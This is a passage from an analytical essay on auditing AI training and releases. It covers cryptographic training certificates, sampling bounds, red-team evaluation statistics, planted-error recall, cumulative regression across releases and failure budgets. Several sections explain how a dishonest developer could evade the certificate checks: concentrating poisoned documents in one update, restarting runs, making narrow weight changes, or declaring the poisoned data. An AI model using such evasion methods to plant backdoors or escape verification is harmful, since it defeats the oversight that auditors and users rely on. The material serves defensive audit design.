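4. For a check, it restores the earlier state, repeats the declared calculation and compares the results.
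5. It signs the entries, links them to the previous ones and replaces the signing key.

The developer must commit to an update before finding out whether the program will check it. The replay happens immediately on the same machine, so the results should match almost exactly. This leaves a forger almost none of the tolerance for mismatched results that weakened proof-of-learning.

Without doing any training, the verifier checks the signatures and the random choices, confirms that every update starts where the previous one ended, and compares the finished model with its fingerprint. The certificate also contains a fingerprint of every short run of tokens in the data, so a verifier can check whether the data included a particular test question. A paraphrased question has different fingerprints, so the search would miss it.

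#### What the system assumes and costs

Liu and Sharma consider a dishonest developer who may control the training code, data, memory and storage. They assume that the developer can't break standard cryptography or tamper with a small, deliberately obscured program that holds the signing keys. The second assumption is much riskier because the program runs on the developer's own hardware. An AI agent spent eight hours trying to forge a certificate and failed, but the system hasn't had a professional security audit. Their mathematical proof also assumes a stronger form of protection than the fast version of the system uses.

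Tests of the system used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, trained on one or two GPUs. For the largest model, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. Frontier models are trained on thousands of chips, and nobody has shown that the system works at that scale.

#### What a verifier can still miss

If the system checks 1% of updates, a single bad update escapes 99% of the time. With n bad updates, the chance that the checks miss all of them is 0.99ⁿ:

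| Bad updates | Chance of escape, 1% checked | Chance of escape, 10% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 500 | 0.7% | practically zero |

Liu and Sharma report that secret training data is almost certain to be detected if there is enough of it for meaningful poisoning, but their simulated attackers spread the data evenly over the run. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 250 updates, the chance of detection is 92%. All 250 would also fit into one update of half a million tokens, and putting them there would cut the chance to 1%. This may plant a behaviour less reliably than scattering the documents, but the lower chance of detection gives an attacker a reason to try it.

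Attackers could also restart training until the checks happened to miss every bad update. To prevent this, the rules allow one attempt per registered run and count an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma write that even without these rules, an attacker would need 100 full training runs on average to get past the checks by luck. That is true for about 460 bad updates, but with 100 bad updates the average is fewer than three runs.

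Liu and Sharma's proof also offers little protection against a narrow change to the weights, because the replay compares only a compressed fingerprint and one weight chosen at random. Suppose the fingerprint reduces each row of 4,096 weights to 41 numbers. A change that leaves those numbers intact must alter at least 42 weights. If it altered only 42 in a model with 2 billion, the random choice would hit one of them about once in 48 million replays. In experiments, however, Liu and Sharma deliberately searched for harmful changes that the fingerprint would miss, and it still detected every altered model they report.

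The certificate covers only what happens between the starting weights and the final ones. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, a behaviour already hidden in that model remains there. The system can store a test's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't check the scoring, so it would preserve a drifting grader's mistakes. It also accepts any data the developer declares. A training run that includes 250 poisoned documents gets a valid certificate if the developer declares them, and a verifier who doesn't know the trigger phrase can't search for it.

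## Sampling audits and limits on accumulated loss

Records can be false even when they have a valid certificate or an unbroken hash chain, so auditors still need to check whether they are true. Checking every record is usually too expensive, but auditors can check a random sample and estimate how many errors the rest could contain.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

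p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln 20, which is 2.996. A limit of 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 items without an error. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the exact number as 2,995. If the auditors find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it rises to 6.3/n.

In the earlier example of 100,000 labels, an auditor who rechecked 100 labels in the first week usually found nothing wrong. An audit of 3,000 labels would miss all 200 flipped labels about 0.2% of the time.

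A 95% confidence limit of 0.1% means that if the true error rate were higher, an audit of this size would find no errors less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. A store with an error rate below the limit can still often fail the audit. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, only 22% of such audits find no errors.

The auditors also have to choose n in advance, unless they use a confidence sequence, which lets them decide as they go whether to continue. *RiLACS* (2021) uses confidence sequences for election audits. If the auditors run ten audits and want a 95% chance that all ten limits hold, each audit can have only a 0.5% chance of error. That raises the number of clean items needed per audit from 2,995 to about 5,300.

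*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on the rate is 0.57%. But a model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing the same test. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely from that model as from one with half the rate, so it hardly distinguishes the two. Two clean tests of this size, one in January and one in June, therefore can't rule out that a rate this low doubled in between.

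Readers can calculate these limits only if the report gives the counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures. Two failures in 500 trials, for example, round to 0%.

An audit's failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among all 1,640. Readers can therefore estimate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses.

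### Rare faults and clustered faults

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small part of the data. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 labels are for medical pages, and 50 of those are wrong. A random sample of 3,000 labels includes about 15 medical ones, and the chance that it contains none of the 50 errors is 22%. Even if all 15 medical labels are correct, the upper limit on the error rate for medical pages is 18%.

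Stratified sampling avoids this by taking a set number of items from each group. The auditors might check 300 of the 500 medical labels and 2,700 of the other 99,500. If they find 30 errors in the first group and 3 in the second, the raw error rate is 33 in 3,000, or 1.1%, which is far higher than the rate for the whole store because they deliberately oversampled the medical labels, the group with the higher error rate.

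To correct for this, they divide the number of errors found in each group by the fraction of the group they checked. They found 30 errors in the 60% of medical labels they checked, which gives an estimate of 30/0.6 = 50 errors. For the other labels, they found 3 errors in a 2.7% sample, which gives about 111. The estimated total is 161 errors, or 0.16% of the store.

Clustered faults make an audit less informative when auditors sample whole batches. If the 100,000 labels come in 1,000 batches of 100, and a faulty batch is wrong throughout, checking every label in 30 random batches gives only 30 independent results, not 3,000. This raises the upper limit from 0.1% to 9.5%. Picking 3,000 labels individually at random keeps the limit at 0.1%, however the faults are clustered.

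Test prompts are often clustered because their writers produce many variants of one template. If each template has 25 variants and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the formula given earlier for related questions yields a factor of 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Kaur warns that using this reduced number in the exact formula gives only a rough limit, and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the correlation.

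#### Sampling by risk

Financial auditors often choose transactions with probability proportional to their value. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that in both elections and accounts, most errors are zero or small, but a few can be very large. In such cases, the number of wrong items is a poor measure of the total damage.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, estimate the misstated share of all the money in a company's records. In the first draw, transaction i contributes

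f(i) × π(i)/q(i)

where f(i) is the misstated fraction of its value, π(i) is its share of the total value, and q(i) is the chance of selecting it. If the auditors select by value, q equals π and the correction disappears. If a transaction is four times as likely to be selected as its value would justify, the formula divides its contribution by four. For training data, π could be the share of training steps that use a document.

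The auditors can also use an AI system to predict which transactions are wrong, and select those more often. The estimate remains valid even if the predictions are bad, because the formula corrects for each transaction's chance of selection. But every transaction that could be wrong must have some chance of being selected. If a faulty transaction has only a tiny chance, the auditors will rarely see it, and when they do, it will dominate the estimate. In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, value-based and AI-guided selection both needed fewer checks than uniform sampling.

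A filter that flags suspicious items can also reduce the work, because if people check everything it flags, they only need to sample the rest. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) calculates how large that sample must be. If the filter leaves 20% of items unflagged and missed faults may make up at most 0.1% of all items, then up to 0.5% of the unflagged items may be faulty. Checking that limit takes a sample of 598 items, all clean, instead of the 2,995 needed without the filter.

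A sample can support a limit only for data it could have included. For example, an audit of labels made before July gives no limit for labels made in August. In Kaur's comparison, prompts within two public safety benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other, but only about 0.06 to real user requests. A clean result on those benchmarks doesn't establish a limit on the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use without a further assumption. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur had no large collection of attacks to compare them with.

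### Planted errors and the recall of reviewers

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the 3/n rule but first advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. If reviewers notice only 80% of errors, an audit that finds none limits the error rate to 3.75/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires auditing about 3,750 items.

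Developers can measure recall with seeded faults, which are errors planted on purpose. Suppose they plant 50 wrong labels, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 12 real errors. The estimated recall is 40/50, or 80%, so the estimated number of real errors is 12/0.8 = 15, which leaves about three undetected.

The estimate has a typical error of about two, partly because 50 planted errors give only a rough measure of recall and partly because chance may have raised or lowered the number of real errors the reviewers found. Developers should work on a copy of the data or keep a list of the planted errors. Otherwise the ten planted errors that the reviewers missed will stay in the data, and they will outnumber the real errors that the reviewers missed.

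The calculation is valid only if reviewers find real errors as easily as planted ones, and often they don't. A program that swaps labels at random creates obvious mistakes, such as "unreliable" on a page from a national weather service. Real mistakes are more likely to involve borderline pages. If reviewers find only 40% of the real errors, the 12 they found imply a total of 30.

A second team can test this assumption by reviewing the same items independently. If it finds 10 real errors and the first team found only 6 of them, the first team's recall on real errors looks closer to 60% than 80%, and the estimated total becomes 20. With only 10 errors, an overlap this low would still happen about one time in eight if recall were really 80%, so the developers would need more data. A high overlap is less informative, because both teams may find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

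Developers can also base planted errors on real ones, especially those that earlier reviews missed, and report recall separately for easy and difficult cases. If reviewers can tell which errors are planted, the planted ones probably aren't realistic enough.

Recall differs a lot between reviewers. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* describes 30 reviewers who judged whether patients had been harmed by their care. The researchers didn't know the correct answers for certain, so they used a statistical model to estimate each reviewer's accuracy. Estimated recall ranged from 6% to 93% and averaged 65%. Planted errors should therefore go to every reviewer.

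On average, the reviewers correctly cleared 82% of the harmless cases. At those averages, reviewers checking 1,000 items that contain 10 real errors would flag about 6 or 7 of the errors, along with 178 correct items. Someone has to remove these false alarms before dividing the number of flagged items by recall.

Planted faults can test both people and programs. For instance, developers could use them to measure the recall of automated scans of past training runs.

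### Small losses in a series of releases

Even an accurate check of each change can let a model get steadily worse. Suppose a company accepts a weekly release if it scores no more than 0.2 points below the previous one. Every release could pass while the model loses as much as 10.4 points over 52 weeks. This is another rolling baseline, since each accepted release becomes the baseline for the next.

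The losses are likely to go in the same direction if the company has a reason to accept them. A smaller or more compressed model costs less to run, so developers may keep trading a little accuracy for speed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined published claims about compressed models and found that none of the sources stated how much loss was acceptable. The paper applied a limit of 2 percentage points to every claim. Without a stated limit, nobody can calculate how much total loss a series of compressions is allowed to cause.

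Drug researchers call this problem biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials, and effectiveness declines over time.

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, notes that regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half the effect of the old one. If each trial compared its new drug only with the previous one, the effect could fall to 12.5% of the original after three generations without any trial breaking the rule.

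Bio-creep is more likely when some patients receive the other group's treatment, because the groups become more alike and the measured difference shrinks. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same could happen when a company compares two releases on live traffic. If 10% of requests in each group go to the wrong release, a true loss of 0.25 points is measured as 0.2 and passes.

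*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials against a placebo. Another solution is to test all the options in one trial, as *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does for different lengths of treatment. Software developers can similarly store old releases and test them beside the new one.

### Approval policies for medical software

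In 2019 the FDA, the US medical regulator, published a discussion paper on letting companies update approved AI software under rules agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines what would happen if such rules approved updates automatically.

The simulated software classified patients as sick or healthy. It was scored on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identified) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared). An update was acceptable if it beat the reference model on at least one score and was no more than 5 points worse on the other.

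The next table shows the policies and the specificity of the last approved model in two simulations, averaged over 50 runs. Sensitivity was within half a point of specificity in every case.

| Policy | Rule | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Approve everything | Not reported | 71.2% |
| Reset | Compare with the last approved model | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Compare with the original model | 77.8% | 74.9% |
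| BAC | Compare with all approved models and limit the number of bad approvals | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, but allow more risk after proven improvements | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Fixed | Keep the original | 78.7% | 69.7% |

In the first simulation, the manufacturer proposed models that were 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which score got worse. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the current model, but two in a row made both scores worse. Reset approved about nine of these changes in 200 steps and lost around 7 points. The policies that compared new models with the original or with all approved models lost about one point.

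In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 steps, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. Baseline did poorly because it approved almost anything that beat the weak original, including models much worse than the current one. Reset did slightly better than BAC and BABR. Comparing models with a fixed original therefore prevents a decline below the starting point, but doesn't protect later improvements.

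BAC and BABR also control errors across many decisions. If a policy tests 52 harmful updates and has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one, it will approve 2.6 of them on average. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 steps below 0.2. All tests in the window share this allowance, so an equal split gives each test an error rate of about 1.3%. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model, so bio-creep counts as an error.

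#### What the stricter policies cost

Stricter tests delay good updates. In a simulation where the manufacturer kept retraining a model on more data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a specificity of 95% to 96%. But average specificity over the 40 steps was 92.8% with Blind, 87.9% with Reset and 85.8% with BAC, so patients would have spent longer with the older, less accurate model under Reset and BAC.

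In another simulation, each proposal was 4 points better than the current model. Blind approved 18 updates and BAC approved 3, although both ended near 80%. The paper's text describes a 4% difference between the final models of BABR and Reset, but its table gives 80.2% for both. Their averages over time did differ, at 75.7% for BABR and 77.0% for Reset.

The guarantees assume that the ranking of models stays roughly constant. When the simulated models took turns being better, BAC ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the unchanged original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, states that the earlier policies control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Medical data often drift, so this is a serious restriction. Feng and colleagues add that BAC and BABR can't control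 errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance over time. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years as one possible solution, with automatic approval in between.

### A limit on the total loss

The company with weekly releases could limit cumulative loss to, say, one point of accuracy below January's release. Five releases that each lose 0.2 points would reach that limit. The company would then have to reject any release that lowered accuracy further, even a much faster model, until other changes had regained some accuracy.

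A developer should measure accumulated loss by testing the new release directly against January's. If it instead adds up 52 weekly differences, each measured on fresh questions with independent errors, the total has about seven times the error of a single comparison (√52 ≈ 7.2).

A direct comparison with the year-old model also takes fewer questions. By the formula used earlier for tests that ask both models the same questions, ruling out a loss of 0.2 points takes about 61,800 questions if 4% of answers change, while ruling out a loss of one point takes about 2,500. Even if the year-old model differs more, so that 10% of answers change, 6,200 are enough to rule out a one-point loss.

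The reference has to move up when the model improves. If June's release scores 5 points higher than January's, a limit of one point below January would allow later releases to fall 6 points below June's. The company can therefore make June's release the new reference once tests have confirmed the improvement, but it should never replace a reference with a worse one.

Controlling errors over the whole year requires more questions. With 2,500 questions and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a release at the limit, a release as good as the reference passes 80% of the time. If the company wants at most 0.2 expected mistakes in 52 decisions, each test can have only a 0.38% chance of wrongly accepting a release at the limit, and the release that matches the reference passes just 43% of the time. Raising that back to 80% takes about 4,900 questions a week. Reusing the same questions every week would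 save money, but developers could gradually tune their releases to them. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each update only on data collected after the update was proposed.

### Failure budgets

A failure budget limits how many failures a service may have for a given number of requests. Bajaj weights failures by severity: 3 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. She then calculates

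budget use = (weighted failures per 1,000 requests / limit) × 100%

The limit depends on the risk class:

| Risk class | Example | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Document search | 20 |
| Experimental | Research prototype | 100 |

Below 50% the status is "healthy", from 50% to 80% "elevated", from 80% to 100% "warning", and above 100% "breached".

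Bajaj's main example miscalculates how much of its failure budget a credit service has used. The service has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, which makes 5 weighted failures, or 0.05 per 1,000. With a limit of 1 per 1,000, it has used 5% of its budget and is healthy. Bajaj reports 50% and a warning, although even 50% would only be "elevated" by her own thresholds. Her chatbot example, with 4 weighted failures in 500,000 requests, follows the formula and gives 0.16%.

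The mistake makes the budget look stricter than it is. For 100,000 credit decisions, the limit is 100 weighted failures, which allows up to 33 critical ones. A bank that finds this unacceptable should lower the limit.

The share of the budget used also depends on the period measured. Bajaj's definition counts all failures and requests up to the present, while her example covers one month. Suppose the credit service has 5 weighted failures in each of 11 months and then 150 in the twelfth. The last month uses 150% of its budget, but the year's total of 205 weighted failures in 1.2 million requests uses only 17% of the budget for the year. Separate monthly figures would reveal the problem.

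#### Failures that nobody detects

The formula counts only observed failures, so a team could halve its reported budget use by switching off half its monitoring. To prevent this, the team can divide the weighted failures by the monitor's recall. The credit service's 5% then becomes 6.25% at 80% recall and 50% at 10% recall.

Recall may differ by type of failure, so using a single recall figure can give a misleading estimate. If monitoring finds half of the critical failures but only a fifth of the high-severity ones, the estimate is 3/0.5 + 2/0.2 = 16 weighted failures, or 16% of the budget.

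Bajaj found that 19 of 36 public incidents were silent, which shows why an adjustment is needed, but a team can't use that figure to determine the recall for a particular service. It can estimate its own monitor's recall by submitting test applications known to produce wrong decisions and measuring the share of those decisions that the monitor flags.

Small counts need a further allowance for chance. Two observed failures in 100,000 requests are compatible with a true rate of observed failures as high as 6.3 per 100,000. At that upper rate, if all the failures were critical, the service would use 24% of its budget with a monitor recall of 80%, and 189% with a recall of 10%.
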